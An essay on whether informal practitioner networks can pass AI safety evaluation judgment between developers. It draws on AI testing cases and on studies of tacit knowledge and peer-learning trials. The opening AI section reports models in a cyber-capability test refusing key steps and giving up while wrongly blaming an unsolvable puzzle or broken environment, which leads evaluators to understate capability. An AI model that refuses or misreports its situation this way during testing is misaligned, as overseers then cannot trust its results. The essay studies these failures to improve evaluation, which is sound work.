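# Can informal practitioner networks pass on AI safety judgment that written policy cannot?

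## The question and the terms it uses

Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, test new models for abilities that could help someone cause great harm, such as breaking into computer networks or making a biological weapon. Several have published policies that tie safeguards to the test results. The staff who run the tests still make many decisions that the policies do not settle. Safety judgment is the ability to decide well about a risk when written rules do not settle what to do.

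A practitioner network is a group of people who do similar work in different organisations and exchange experience. It might transfer safety judgment from one AI developer to another, or it might transfer little more than documents or the appearance of good practice. Much of what researchers know about this comes from hospitals, business firms, nuclear power stations and airlines rather than from AI.

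### A low score on a hacking test

Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) describe a case where such decisions came up in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*. Many of them work at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models. They tested how well a model could attack computer systems by giving it Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level puzzles that each require finding a piece of text hidden behind a system's defences. The model had a command line, a Python interpreter and a generous allowance of text for each attempt. It tried every puzzle ten times and scored unexpectedly low.

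The researchers did not have to decide whether to release anything, but suppose a developer's team had the same result. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the "High" level in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI commits not to release a model at that level until safeguards have reduced the risk enough. This condition does not apply below "High", so a low score roughly means "proceed", and the team's main decision is whether to believe the score.

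Dubois and colleagues checked the score by reading some of the low-scoring transcripts, the full records of what the model received, wrote and did. In several, the model had declined a key step as "too dangerous" or had stopped halfway. A search for words like "sorry" found a few more cases but missed others, because models phrase refusals in many ways. The team then had a second language model sort the transcripts into four classes, from an earnest attempt to a persistent refusal. While checking its work by hand, they found models that had given up and blamed an unsolvable puzzle or a broken test environment, and they widened one of the classes to include these cases. They published counts of refusals but no corrected score, so readers cannot tell from the paper how far the original score understated the model's ability.

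Refusals don't reliably show how dangerous a model is, since a determined attacker may find a way around them. But nothing in a "proceed if below threshold" policy would have led anyone to look for refusals.

One decision that such a policy leaves open is whether the team tried hard enough at elicitation, the effort put into getting a model to show its full ability during a test. Elicitation can include better prompts, access to software tools, several attempts with the best one kept, and extra training on similar tasks. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which these techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI ability, cites work by the evaluation organisation METR in which, on certain tasks, the choice of elicitation mattered much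 more than the choice of model version. The same model could therefore score above or below a threshold depending on who tested it and for how long.

Developers know this and partly address it in their policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades one company's policy at 75% for its treatment of the problem. The policy names several elicitation techniques and commits the company to matching its effort to the resources of likely attackers, but the paper faults it for not specifying those resources or how much computing power to use for extra training. Anthropic (2026) records in the running log of changes to its own policy that some of its evaluations up to October 2024 lacked basic techniques such as letting the model reason step by step. The company judged the risk of a serious underestimate to be low. It had also finished one round of testing three days late,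 using the extra days to improve elicitation. It later lengthened the interval between rounds from three months to six to avoid rushing that work.

The team must also decide whether a failure came from the model or the test. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, collect examples of tests that understated ability because of a missing tool, a scoring bug or conflicting instructions. Their own worked example is a test of airline customer service, so it illustrates the method but is not evidence about danger. They looked for tasks that nearly every model failed, and for tasks where the stronger models did relatively worse, which suggests that something other than ability affected the results. After checking these tasks by hand, they found faults in 25 of the test's 50 tasks. Removing the faulty tasks raised the average score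 of 13 models from 20.8% to 40.0%, counting only tasks that a model got right five times out of five. The average was about ten tasks both before and after the removal, so the models had passed almost none of the faulty ones.

Evaluators also have to judge whether an odd transcript deserves a week of somebody's time. In the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), nine countries and the European Union advise evaluators to read transcripts, especially those of failed or anomalous runs. They leave open which checks a team short of money should do first. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which dates from before February 2025, sets out tiers of effort. Automated tests take a few days. If they turn up something concerning or surprising, testers add a week or two of manual work,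 and after that perhaps several weeks with outside experts. The hacking case shows a weakness in this approach. A low score does not look concerning, so poor elicitation in the automated tests can prevent the later tiers from starting, unless someone finds the low score itself surprising. UK AISI lists such false negatives among its open questions.

People still have to interpret a sound test score. OpenAI's "High" level for biology depends on whether a model gives novices "meaningful" help, and no test directly measures whether help is meaningful. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of safety leaders can recommend release or ask for more evaluation, and the company's leadership decides. Explaining a February rewrite of its policy, Anthropic (2026) reported that preset capability levels had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models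 passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those results could not establish that the risk was high. Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, did not cross the threshold for helping to make novel chemical or biological weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models.

### Tests, know-how and paperwork

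An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, gives the industry's narrower definition, which covers only capabilities. Red-teaming is a deliberate attempt to make an AI system fail or cause harm, so that its makers can fix the weakness. The term comes from military war games by way of computer security. At a December 2024 workshop on AI testing held by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, participants acknowledged that red-teaming had no agreed best practices. CSET also notes that people often use "red-teaming" and "elicitation" interchangeably, and that red-teaming can prove that a weakness exists but never that none does. Testers therefore have no mechanical way to decide whether they have looked hard enough.

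Tacit knowledge is know-how that a skilled person uses but has not put, or cannot fully put, into words. A tester who has never written down which error messages tend to mean a broken test could do so in an afternoon. But if the tester recognises a suspicious transcript without being able to explain how, a document may not help much. Scholars disagree about how much knowledge is of this second kind, and their case studies come later. UK AISI, which calls elicitation "part science, part craft", wrote a checklist for its staff and left the more intuitive and creative parts to norms that develop in what it calls a community of practice. The members of that community, though, all work for one organisation and can look at the same confidential material.

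Codification means turning know-how into documents, checklists, datasets or software that others can use without meeting the author. In the hacking case, somebody noticed by reading that the model was refusing. The team then built an automatic scanner for the problem and published the code, so anyone can now run it on other tests without the skill needed to spot the problem in the first place. But the scanner cannot lead them to suspect a fault that nobody has yet described. Codified rules also tend to leave part of the decision to the user. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests using 70–80% of test items to tune the elicitation and keeping the rest for the final result, but adds in a footnote that these shares are a rule of thumb and that absolute numbers usually matter more.

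Much of what testers know has not yet been published. Dubois and colleagues write that much of the field's knowledge about analysing transcripts comes from informal experiments and anecdote rather than systematic research.

Symbolic compliance means adopting policies, titles or procedures that signal safety without changing what people do. A developer could add "we review transcripts" to its policy, have an employee open ten files on the afternoon before release, and file a signed form. The form would not show how this differed from the work that Dubois and colleagues did. This can happen without bad faith, because the employee may believe that opening the files was the procedure.

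### From a message between friends to an inspection

Casual contact is at the least structured end of the range. A tester messages a former colleague at another company to ask whether a strange result looks familiar, or two people compare notes after a conference talk. These exchanges have no agenda or minutes.

Standing forums are more formal. They include the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, and the government network that issued the guidance on automated evaluation. Such bodies often produce documents, but these do not cover everything. The government network's guidance leaves out red-teaming and the interpretation of results, where much of the judgment lies.

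A collaborative is a programme in which teams from several hospitals work on one problem, compare data and learn from each other. It has a start date, a target and usually some paid staff. A peer-review body, at the formal end of the range, is an industry organisation that sends experienced staff from member companies to inspect another member's work. Some of these bodies can impose sanctions on a member that does badly, as happens in nuclear power.

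Most of the evidence concerns organised networks, which are easier to study than friendships. A collaborative has a member list and a start date, so a researcher can compare what happened before and after it began. This evidence bears only indirectly on informal networks. If a collaborative works, the cause may be its coaches, data or deadlines, which a group of acquaintances lacks. If it fails, casual contact might still succeed, because people may admit to a friend what they would not report to a programme.

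### What an improvement can mean

Suppose testers at a developer with a weak record start meeting testers from a stronger one, and a year later the weaker team catches more faulty tests. At least four things could explain the improvement, and in practice they occur together.

| What happened | What the weaker team gained | How it handles a fault that nobody has described |
|---|---|---|
| Judgment passed on | An eye for warning signs its members used to miss, and a sense of which ones matter | Often catches it |
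| Documents passed on | A checklist or scanner built for known faults | Catches it if it resembles a known one |
| Only appearances passed on | A new policy, job title or form | Misses it, with the paperwork in order |
| Background trend | Better tools or more practice, which teams outside the network gained as well | Does about as well as an outside team |

A background trend is improvement that would have happened without the programme under study. It is a serious rival explanation in AI testing, where free software for reading transcripts has spread quickly and everyone has had more practice. Passing on documents is still useful. If a scanner finds most refusals, a developer is better off with it, whatever its staff have learned. But this doesn't show that the network passed on judgment, and a cheaper method than meetings might have delivered the same material.

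To tell these apart, a study has to measure what people do when they face a case, not count policies, attendance or satisfied participants. One workable method would be to have teams review transcripts for which the researchers already know whether the test was faulty or the model really lacked the ability. Some of the faults should be of kinds that no shared document describes. The study should count false alarms as well as faults caught, because a team that distrusts every result will catch every fault but never finish an evaluation. Agreement between teams is a weaker measure because a network can spread mistakes as easily as insights.

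The study also needs a control group, which is a set of similar teams that do not take part, to show how much teams were improving anyway. Choosing this group is hard because of self-selection. The teams that volunteer for a network are likely to be the ones that already cared about the problem or had staff to spare, and they might have improved more than others even without the network. Randomisation deals with this by letting chance decide which teams join. With enough teams, the two groups will be alike on average in everything else, including motives that researchers did not think to measure.

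The most informative test of whether contact adds anything to documents would give all the teams the same written guidance and hold meetings for only a randomly chosen half. There are too few frontier developers for randomising whole companies to give reliable results. A researcher could randomise teams or individual testers instead, but colleagues talk to each other, so what one learned in the meetings would soon reach the control group.

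## Case studies of skill that did not travel on paper

Sociologists and economists have interviewed skilled people and watched them work in laboratories, clinics, repair crews and steel mills to learn how they pass on what they know. These studies had no control groups, so they can't show how much personal contact helps on average. But they show in detail what written accounts left out and how people learned it.

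### Three kinds of tacit knowledge

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *Tacit Knowing* (1962) that "there are things that we know but cannot tell." His example was a cyclist who knows how to ride but can't explain how she keeps her balance. People usually quote his later version, that we can know more than we can tell.

In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), the sociologist Harry Collins divided tacit knowledge into three kinds, according to why people may fail to put it into words. Relational tacit knowledge is what someone could describe if they made the effort. Somatic tacit knowledge is physical skill that a person has but can't explain, such as balancing on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and people acquire it by living in that society, as they do the rules of a language.

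Most of the AI evaluation judgment described so far looks relational. A tester who notices that a model has been refusing tasks can say so, and Dubois and colleagues turned that observation into a scanner. Hardly any of the judgment seems somatic, but part may be collective. Whether a model's help to a novice is "meaningful", or whether a team has tried hard enough, depends partly on standards a profession develops together, and AI evaluators are a young profession scattered across competing companies. The interviews with red-teamers discussed later give more direct evidence.

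If most of the judgment is relational, testers could in principle write it down. Collins's two best-known case studies concern skills of roughly this sort, and written accounts still conveyed them poorly.

### A laser that nobody built from a paper

Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, traced how laboratories learned to build a new kind of gas laser. A Canadian defence laboratory announced the laser in 1970 after keeping it secret for two years. The project was small. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and someone who had built the simplest version before could build another in a few days. Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, interviewed their staff, and later visited the five North American laboratories involved in bringing the technique to Britain. He could tell clearly whether a team had learned the skill by whether its laser worked.

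Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had learned from one that already had a working laser, through visits, telephone calls or staff who moved between them. Collins also twice heard of failed attempts to learn from a go-between who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser.

Some of the gaps in the published articles were deliberate. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article always contained enough to show you had done the work but never enough to let anyone else do it. Other gaps were accidental, and Collins gave an example in Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*. Someone working from a circuit diagram would naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, leaving the wire to the electrode too long for the laser to work.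 Someone who had visited another laboratory would instead build a frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

Contact could also mislead people. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the electrodes had to be machined very precisely. A team that tried to do this found it impossibly difficult. Meanwhile, another British laboratory had built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape, and an American laboratory had built one with lengths of aluminium banister rail. Collins estimated that collaboration could have saved about six months and £2,000.

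The British universities rarely helped one another, mainly because they felt they were competing. No one reported being refused a visit outright, but some hosts showed only part of their equipment. Others answered questions but volunteered nothing, so visitors didn't learn what they hadn't thought to ask about. One scientist described his approach as "the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". When Collins told the laboratories who else was working on the problem, they arranged no new contacts. However, one government laboratory, which was far enough ahead of the universities to have little to fear from them, helped nearly everyone.

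Collins acknowledged that a new, experimental field probably suited his argument unusually well. His map of who learned from whom also left out unproductive visits, so it can't be used to estimate how often visits failed. He does mention that attempts to build the laser after a visit often failed and led to more visits and calls, partly because the laboratories giving advice did not fully understand their own lasers.

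Collins also noted a newer article with scale drawings, part numbers and instructions for making a special cutting tool. An American university was trying to build a laser from it, but had begun by telephoning its authors to check the measurements. He published before he knew how the attempt turned out.

### Learning when to distrust a low reading

Collins's other case is closer to AI evaluation because it concerns a measurement. Collins (2000), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire*, followed physicists trying to measure how slowly vibrations die away in a sapphire crystal, expressed as a quality factor, or Q. A higher Q means slower decay. For about 20 years, a team at Moscow State University had reported values of up to 400 million. Nobody outside Moscow had got above about 50 million, and some Western scientists doubted the Russian figures.

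To measure Q, a physicist hangs the crystal in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber, sets it vibrating and times the decay. Energy can leak through the thread, the clamp that holds it or the remaining air, so most faults make Q look too low. Similarly, most faults in tests of AI ability make the score too low, although leaked answers can raise it.

In the summer of 1998, physicists from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow, and a Russian physicist, whom Collins calls "Checkhov", then spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high Q. The Glasgow team afterwards tried twenty ways of hanging a crystal he had left them, but never measured a Q above about 20 million. When they told him, he checked his notebooks and found that the crystal was worse than he had said. They still carried on, because they had watched him work and trusted him. He returned in 1999, and after another week they measured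 a Q of more than 100 million. One of the Glasgow physicists later repeated the result at Stanford without any Russians present.

The team had learned to use shorter suspensions and to replace steel wire with fine silk thread, which they greased with lard or by running it behind an ear. They also did their exploratory runs in a poorer vacuum, which took less time to prepare. And they learned to be patient. Previously, they would have been tempted to accept a Q that stayed the same over a morning's runs, but Checkhov would spend days making tiny adjustments before he believed such a result.

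This is much like deciding whether testers have tried hard enough to bring out an AI model's abilities. But the Glasgow physicists had reason to keep going because they knew of a higher figure and believed it, while a team testing a new model usually has no such figure to aim for.

Some of what the Glasgow group learned was already in print. A book by the Russian team mentioned pork fat and included a diagram with a very short thread, which a reader could easily take as schematic. Readers couldn't tell which of these details mattered. Collins calls this problem "mismatched salience", in which the expert doesn't realise that something needs saying and the learner doesn't know to ask. He distinguishes it from deliberate concealment, from things easier to show than describe, such as the right amount of grease, and from habits whose importance even the expert hasn't noticed. All four fit his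 later category of relational knowledge. He found no sign that deeper, language-like knowledge had passed between Moscow and Glasgow, because both groups already shared the general language of physics.

The Russian results could also be reproduced without contact. An Australian group briefly reported in July 1999 that it had done so independently.

If skill passes mainly from person to person, an organisation could lose it while keeping all its files. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi (1995) argued that if nuclear weapons designers stopped working and trained no successors, anyone who wanted to build the weapons later would have to reinvent part of the know-how.

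### Whether the knowledge is tacit or just unwritten

In *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness* (2000), the economists Robin Cowan, Paul David and Dominique Foray object that researchers use the word "tacit" too freely. They argue that much of the knowledge described this way has not been written down only because doing so would cost more than anyone expects to gain. If the cost falls or the number of likely readers grows, someone will write it down. They add that a group may know a written code so well that its members no longer consult it, which can lead an outsider to think the group relies on knowledge that nobody could write down.

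The sapphire case partly supports them. In a short paper, Collins described much of what the Glasgow team had learned, including its use of ear grease. He also proposed a simple improvement to scientific articles: authors could report how many months and runs their first success took, and how many runs a measurement takes now. AI developers could similarly publish the hours and failed attempts behind an evaluation result, which would give other testers some idea of when it is too early to stop.

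Björn Johnson, Edward Lorenz and Bengt-Åke Lundvall (2002) replied in *Why all this fuss about codified and tacit knowledge?* that written accounts of practical skill remain incomplete, and that readers still need some skill to use them. The laser team that telephoned the scientists who had written a very detailed article is a small example. Both sides can be right about different parts of the same job. Cowan, David and Foray's cost argument fits faults that testers have already identified. It applies less well to things experts don't realise they are doing, since nobody can weigh the cost of writing down what they haven't noticed. Watching experts work can reveal these things.

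### What rival steelmakers told each other

Staff at rival companies sometimes share know-how informally, though people who can explain what they know may not want to explain it to a competitor. For *Cooperation Between Rivals*, the economist Eric von Hippel (1988) interviewed managers at 11 American companies that made steel from scrap. At ten of them, staff routinely traded know-how with other firms, sometimes including direct competitors. An engineer with a problem would call someone he had met at a conference. Some companies trained a competitor's workers for free or sent people to help set up unfamiliar equipment. Von Hippel included the eleventh company, Quanex, because others had named it as an exception. Its managers said they had nothing to learn from the other companies.

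Engineers kept no accounts of the help they traded, but anyone who accepted help was expected to return it, and companies preferred partners who had something useful to offer. Engineers refused to share information they thought was vital to their company's competitive position.

Von Hippel explained this with a simple model. Suppose two companies each have one piece of know-how that the other lacks. Each piece earns any company that has it R if both companies have it, and R + ΔR if only one does. The table shows what the first company earns.

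| | The rival shares | The rival keeps its know-how secret |
|---|---|---|
| **The company shares** | 2R | R |
| **The company keeps its know-how secret** | 2R + ΔR | R + ΔR |

In a single exchange, a company always earns more by keeping its secret. But if R is greater than ΔR, both companies do better by sharing than by both keeping quiet. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which cooperation can benefit both sides if they expect to keep dealing with each other. If ΔR is larger, secrecy is the better policy. Aerospace engineers told von Hippel and his students that they shared freely most of the time, stopped when a big government contract was coming up, and started again after it was awarded. This fits the model, because exclusive knowledge is worth more just before companies compete for a contract.

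An AI developer probably gains little from being the only one to know that a public test contains broken questions. Elicitation methods are a harder case, because a technique that gets more out of a model in a test might also improve the product. Von Hippel suggested that rivals may benefit from sharing information about safety hazards, and mentioned dioxin in the chemical industry, but he had no data. In his model, such a benefit would make ΔR negative, and a company would then earn more by sharing, regardless of what its rival did.

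A larger survey supports much of this account. For *Informal Technology Transfer Between Firms*, Schrader (1990) received usable answers from 294 technical managers in the American steel industry. He asked half of them about the last time they had given information to someone at another steel company, and the other half about the last time they had refused. He could then compare 119 cases of sharing with 85 refusals.

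Managers were more likely to share if they expected help in return and if the person asking was technically knowledgeable. They were less likely to share with a direct competitor, or if the information was important to their own company or hard to get elsewhere. Friendship made no significant difference once someone had asked, though it may have influenced whom people asked. Managers also seemed more willing to share information on matters where companies competed little, including maintenance and compliance with safety rules. That result was statistically significant only when Schrader filled in missing answers with estimates.

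Reciprocity makes it harder to spread safety judgment, because the developer with the weakest testing team has the most to learn but the least to offer in return. Both studies also relied on managers' own accounts. Companies that took part in the exchange did somewhat better, but managers rated their own companies' success, and successful companies may have been more attractive partners. Randomised trials, discussed later, test the effect of rivalry more directly.

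### Shared habits, right and wrong

A steel engineer who gets bad advice will often find out when he tries it. Photocopier repair also gives quick feedback, and some of the best-known research on learning among colleagues comes from it. John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid's *Organizational Learning and Communities-of-Practice* (1991) drew on the anthropologist Julian Orr's fieldwork with Xerox technicians. A community of practice is a group of people who learn a job by doing it and talking about it together.

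The technicians had manuals that prescribed steps for each fault, but in one case the machine's error codes didn't match its behaviour. A technician and a specialist swapped stories about earlier breakdowns and tried out ideas until they found an explanation that fitted. They could then tell the story of this fault to other technicians. But these people worked for the same company, so they had no commercial reason to hold anything back.

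Doctors often get slower and less certain feedback. Gabbay and le May (2004), in *Evidence based guidelines or collectively constructed "mindlines?"*, observed nine doctors and their colleagues at an English general practice over two years, then checked their findings at a second practice. They never saw a clinician follow the textbook steps of finding and appraising research evidence to make a decision, or read a guideline during a consultation except to point out something on a laminated copy on the wall. The clinicians relied on what Gabbay and le May call "mindlines", internalised guidelines built up from experience, some reading and a lot of conversation with trusted colleagues.

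Written guidance still reached the doctors indirectly. One of them wrote the practice's heart failure procedure, largely from guidelines by a team under a respected local cardiologist, who she assumed had used all the evidence. Her colleagues argued at length about whether the procedure was practical but rarely questioned its scientific basis. Both practices had excellent reputations, and the cardiologist's team may well have been right, but Gabbay and le May studied how the doctors made decisions and did not measure whether patients did better as a result.

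Later research has done less to settle this than the number of citations suggests. Wieringa and Greenhalgh (2015), in *10 years of mindlines*, found 340 relevant publications, but 133 mainly mentioned the idea without developing it. They also quote one critic's worry that mindlines could supply "counterfeit evidence".

Chandler, Jones and colleagues (2008) observed 2,082 consultations at two Tanzanian hospitals for *Guidelines and mindlines*. National guidelines told clinicians to test patients with fever for malaria where possible and to consider other illnesses if the test was negative. Clinicians prescribed malaria drugs to 19% of the observed patients at one hospital and 47% at the other. Only 11% and 5% of the patients who received the drugs had tested positive, while the rest had tested negative or had not been tested. Some of the untested patients may have had malaria, but many patients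 probably went without treatment for their actual illness.

The clinicians believed that missing a case of malaria was indefensible. They had picked up this belief from colleagues, their training and public health campaigns, so informal contact wasn't the only source of the error. Some even cited the guidelines in support, saying that a negative test could not rule malaria out. A clinician who gave malaria drugs to someone with another illness was unlikely to be corrected.

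AI evaluators can check some of their judgments quickly but not others. After repairing a broken test, they can run it again and see whether the score changes. But if they wrongly decide that they have tried hard enough to bring out a dangerous ability, they may not find out until someone else gets more out of the model after its release.

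## Randomised trials of coaching, meetings and exchange between firms

In several trials, researchers randomly chose which clinics, companies or workers would have organised contact with others in the same line of work. These trials can show how much contact helps on average, which the case studies could not. Some also compare different forms of contact, from a monthly conference call to a visit from an expert.

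### Calls, coaches and conferences for addiction clinics

More than half of the people who make a first appointment at an American addiction clinic never turn up, partly because of long waits. By the mid-2000s, researchers had tested ways of shortening the wait, such as letting people walk in without an appointment, but the methods were spreading slowly. *Disseminating quality improvement* (Quanbeck, Gustafson and colleagues, 2011) sets out the plan for NIATx 200, a trial of four ways to spread these methods among 201 clinics in five states.

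All the clinics had access to the same online kit, with step-by-step instructions, case studies and ways to measure progress. The researchers randomly assigned each clinic to one of four kinds of support, which lasted 18 months.

| Support | What it involved | Average waiting time | New patients per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group calls | Monthly conference calls in which staff from different clinics discussed problems and got advice from experts and each other | No significant change | No significant change |
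| Coaching | One visit from an expert in improving procedures, then monthly calls and emails | Fell by 4.6 days | Rose by 19.5% |
| Learning sessions | Conferences of several days, twice a year, for staff from many clinics | Fell by 3.5 days | No significant change |
| All three | Calls, coaching and learning sessions | Fell by 4.7 days | Rose by 8.9% |

None of the four groups got significantly more patients to stay through their first four treatment sessions.

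The combination resembles the hospital collaboratives discussed in the next section, and the researchers had expected it to work best. It shortened waits by about as much as coaching alone, but cost $7,930 per clinic, compared with $2,878 for coaching. The researchers did not have the budget to measure what the clinics themselves spent on taking part.

The group calls are the most relevant to informal networks. They had a timetable and a facilitator, but like an informal network, they consisted mostly of people in similar jobs talking about their work, and nobody visited a clinic to see what was going wrong there.

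The calls group was also the trial's comparison group. Similar calls were already open to the public through another NIATx programme, so the researchers treated them as the minimum and left no clinic without support. The trial therefore can't show whether calls are better than nothing, but it does show that clinics with the written kit and a monthly call made no significant progress while coached clinics cut their waits by more than four days. A background trend would have helped both groups, so it can't explain the difference.

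The trial could still have missed a small benefit from the calls. Quanbeck and colleagues chose the number of clinics to reliably detect a difference of about 3.2 days, and a gain of one day would probably have looked like chance. They also counted every clinic in its assigned group, however often its staff took part. They had warned that scheduled calls compete with other work, so low attendance may partly explain the result. An informal network would also have to compete with its members' other work.

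Quanbeck and colleagues describe how coaching might have worked at a typical clinic. Staff read a case study in the online kit about a clinic that had replaced appointments with walk-in hours. Their coach went through it with them in detail, including what data the other clinic had collected and how it had trained its staff. The staff then invited the first three callers on a Monday to come in the next morning. One of the three had to work, so the clinic added walk-in hours at the end of the day and tried again with five callers. After three weeks it was routinely taking walk-ins.

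In this example, the idea came from a document, and the coach helped people fit it to their own clinic, which is a kind of judgment that the kit alone could not supply. However, staff must also report progress to a coach who calls every month, so the trial can't separate the effect of the coach's expertise from the effect of having a deadline.

A later trial, *Enhancing Use of Medications for Opioid Use Disorder Through External Coaching* (2023), supports coaching but leaves the same uncertainty. It covered 75 treatment sites in Florida, Ohio and Wisconsin. The researchers wanted more sites to offer medication for opioid addiction, mainly buprenorphine, which each American clinician could prescribe to only a limited number of patients at the time. The number of patients that clinicians were licensed to treat grew by 6.1% a month at the coached sites and 3.0% at the control sites. Use of buprenorphine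 grew by 5.3% a month at the coached sites and 2.4% at the control sites. Coaching made no difference to the use of another drug, injectable naltrexone.

Growth at the control sites, which had no coach, was about half that at the coached sites. Without this comparison, the researchers might have credited coaching with all of the growth. But only the coached sites belonged to a learning collaborative. According to *Opening the "black box" of organizational coaching for implementation*, which analyses 40 of the coaching calls, clinics also used the calls to work through problems with other organisations. The trial therefore tested coaching and contact between clinics together.

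### Monthly meetings between company managers

Meetings between peers did much better in China. In *Interfirm Relationships and Business Performance*, Cai and Szeidl (2018) recruited 2,820 young companies in Nanchang, with an average of 36 employees. They randomly chose 1,500, put their managers into groups of about ten, and used the other 1,320 companies as the control group. Each group met monthly for a year, usually at a member's premises, where the managers toured the business and then talked for hours about matters such as hiring, borrowing and finding customers. A local government department helped set up the first meetings and picked a leader for each group, who organised the rest.

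During that year, the meetings raised sales by 8.1% relative to the control group. A year after the programme ended, the difference was 10.3%. The managers received printed business information at the first meeting, and the researchers gave the same material to the control group. The design is therefore close to the test proposed earlier, in which everyone gets the documents and only some people meet.

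Cai and Szeidl checked whether managers who attended meetings had only learned to talk about good management without practising it. On a survey of management practices, the answers of managers in the meeting groups scored 0.21 standard deviations higher, a modest improvement. The researchers then asked one randomly chosen worker at each of 739 companies about practices such as whether the company told staff how they had performed. The workers' answers showed an improvement of about the same size. The researchers also compared the sales that managers reported with the companies' books, and found that the meetings had not led managers to exaggerate.

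Learning was only one reason for the growth, since managers also found customers and suppliers through their groups. The companies had all volunteered, and those that ignored the invitation were about half their size on average. Randomisation makes the comparison between volunteers fair, but it can't show how meetings would affect companies that don't want them.

A company randomly assigned to a group whose other members were 10% larger gained about 1% more in sales. Larger companies may have had better managers to learn from, or more business to pass on.

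The Nanchang meetings and the NIATx calls both brought peers together once a month, with very different results. The trials differ in too many ways to isolate the cause, but the Nanchang managers spent about half a day together, saw each other's businesses and attended 87% of the meetings. They also received a government certificate if they came to at least ten of the twelve. The NIATx learning sessions also brought people together in person, and they shortened waits. This fits Collins's finding that the laser builders often needed to see a working device before they knew what to ask.

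Repeated meetings also led to more business relationships and greater trust than a single meeting did. Cai and Szeidl sent 466 of the managers to one extra meeting with people from other groups, which was closer to an evening at a conference. By the end of the year, these managers were doing business with 1.2 more members of their regular group than of the one-time group. They also said they would entrust more money to a member of their regular group.

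Cai and Szeidl estimated that the extra profit was about twice the cost of the meetings, including the managers' time. They suggest that managers had not organised such groups themselves because finding suitable strangers takes effort, trusting them takes time, and the organiser bears the cost while everyone benefits. In the year after the programme, 57% of the managers still met someone from their group about once a month. The provincial authorities later extended the programme to another 5,000 companies, according to Innovations for Poverty Action's *Networking to Improve Business Performance in China*.

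### What managers told their competitors

Von Hippel and Schrader relied on managers' memories of sharing know-how with rivals, but Cai and Szeidl could observe sharing more directly because they planted the information themselves. Halfway through the year, they told randomly chosen managers about two little-known opportunities. One was a government grant of up to 200,000 yuan (about $32,000) for the company. The other was a savings product for the manager's own money that paid almost 7% a year. Telling a competitor about the grant could help it win customers, while telling its manager about the savings product posed little threat.

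The researchers told nobody in some groups and 50% or 80% of the members in others. They then compared uninformed managers who had an informed colleague in their group with those who had none. The table shows how many percentage points more likely managers with an informed colleague were to apply.

| Planted information | Groups with fewer competitors | Groups with more competitors |
|---|---|---|
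| Grant for the company | 41 | 20 |
| Savings product for the manager | 34 | 36 |

Rivalry roughly halved the spread of news about the grant but had no detectable effect on news about the savings product. If managers in competitive groups had talked less or liked each other less, both kinds of news should have spread more slowly. More likely, they held back information that could help a rival.

This agrees with von Hippel's model. If the best elicitation methods are like the grant, people from competing AI developers could meet regularly and get on well without discussing those methods.

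Companies in groups with more competitors gained about as much from the meetings as the others, though the estimates are imprecise. Cai and Szeidl suggest that similar companies may give more useful advice, which could make up for the information they withhold.

The planted information was also easy to pass on, because a manager could describe the grant in a sentence and anyone who heard about it could apply. The experiment shows that rivalry affects what people are willing to say, but it didn't test whether meetings transfer a skill that takes time to learn. Cai and Szeidl cite an experiment in Ghana that comes closer to testing this, in which a new weaving technique spread less when researchers increased competition between participants.

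### Conversations between sales agents

People may also fail to learn from each other because nobody asks. Sandvik, Saouma and colleagues (2020), in *Workplace Knowledge Flows*, ran an experiment at an American call centre whose agents sold television, telephone and internet services. The company routed calls to agents at random, so differences in sales mostly reflected differences between the agents rather than between their customers. An agent at the 75th percentile brought in about 48% more revenue per call than one at the 25th.

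The researchers gave each of 653 agents a randomly chosen partner and divided the pairs into four groups for four weeks. In the structured-meetings group, agents filled in a worksheet about their recent calls, discussed it with their partner and wrote down the partner's advice. Those who handed in the worksheet could have a free lunch together later in the week. In the incentives group, pairs competed for prizes worth about $50 by increasing their joint sales. A third group had both the meetings and the prizes. Pairs in the control group saw their joint results on a screen but got no worksheet or prizes.

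During the four weeks, revenue per call rose by 24% in the structured-meetings group and 13% in the incentives group, compared with the control group. Adding prizes to the meetings made little difference. The abstract of the later journal version of *Workplace Knowledge Flows* reports gains of more than 15% from the meetings.

Agents might have sold more because they had learned something or because they were trying harder. To find out which, Sandvik and colleagues followed the agents for another 20 weeks. Sales by agents who had only competed for prizes soon fell back to the control group's level, as one would expect if the prizes had made them work harder for a while. Agents who had held the meetings were still selling 18% to 21% more than the control group.

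Weaker agents in the structured-meetings group gained about $17 more per call if they had a strong partner than if they had another weak one. The average before the experiment was about $61 per call. In the incentives group, the partner's ability made no significant difference. This is further evidence that the meetings did more than cheer people up or make them reflect on their own calls, since those effects should not have depended much on who the partner was.

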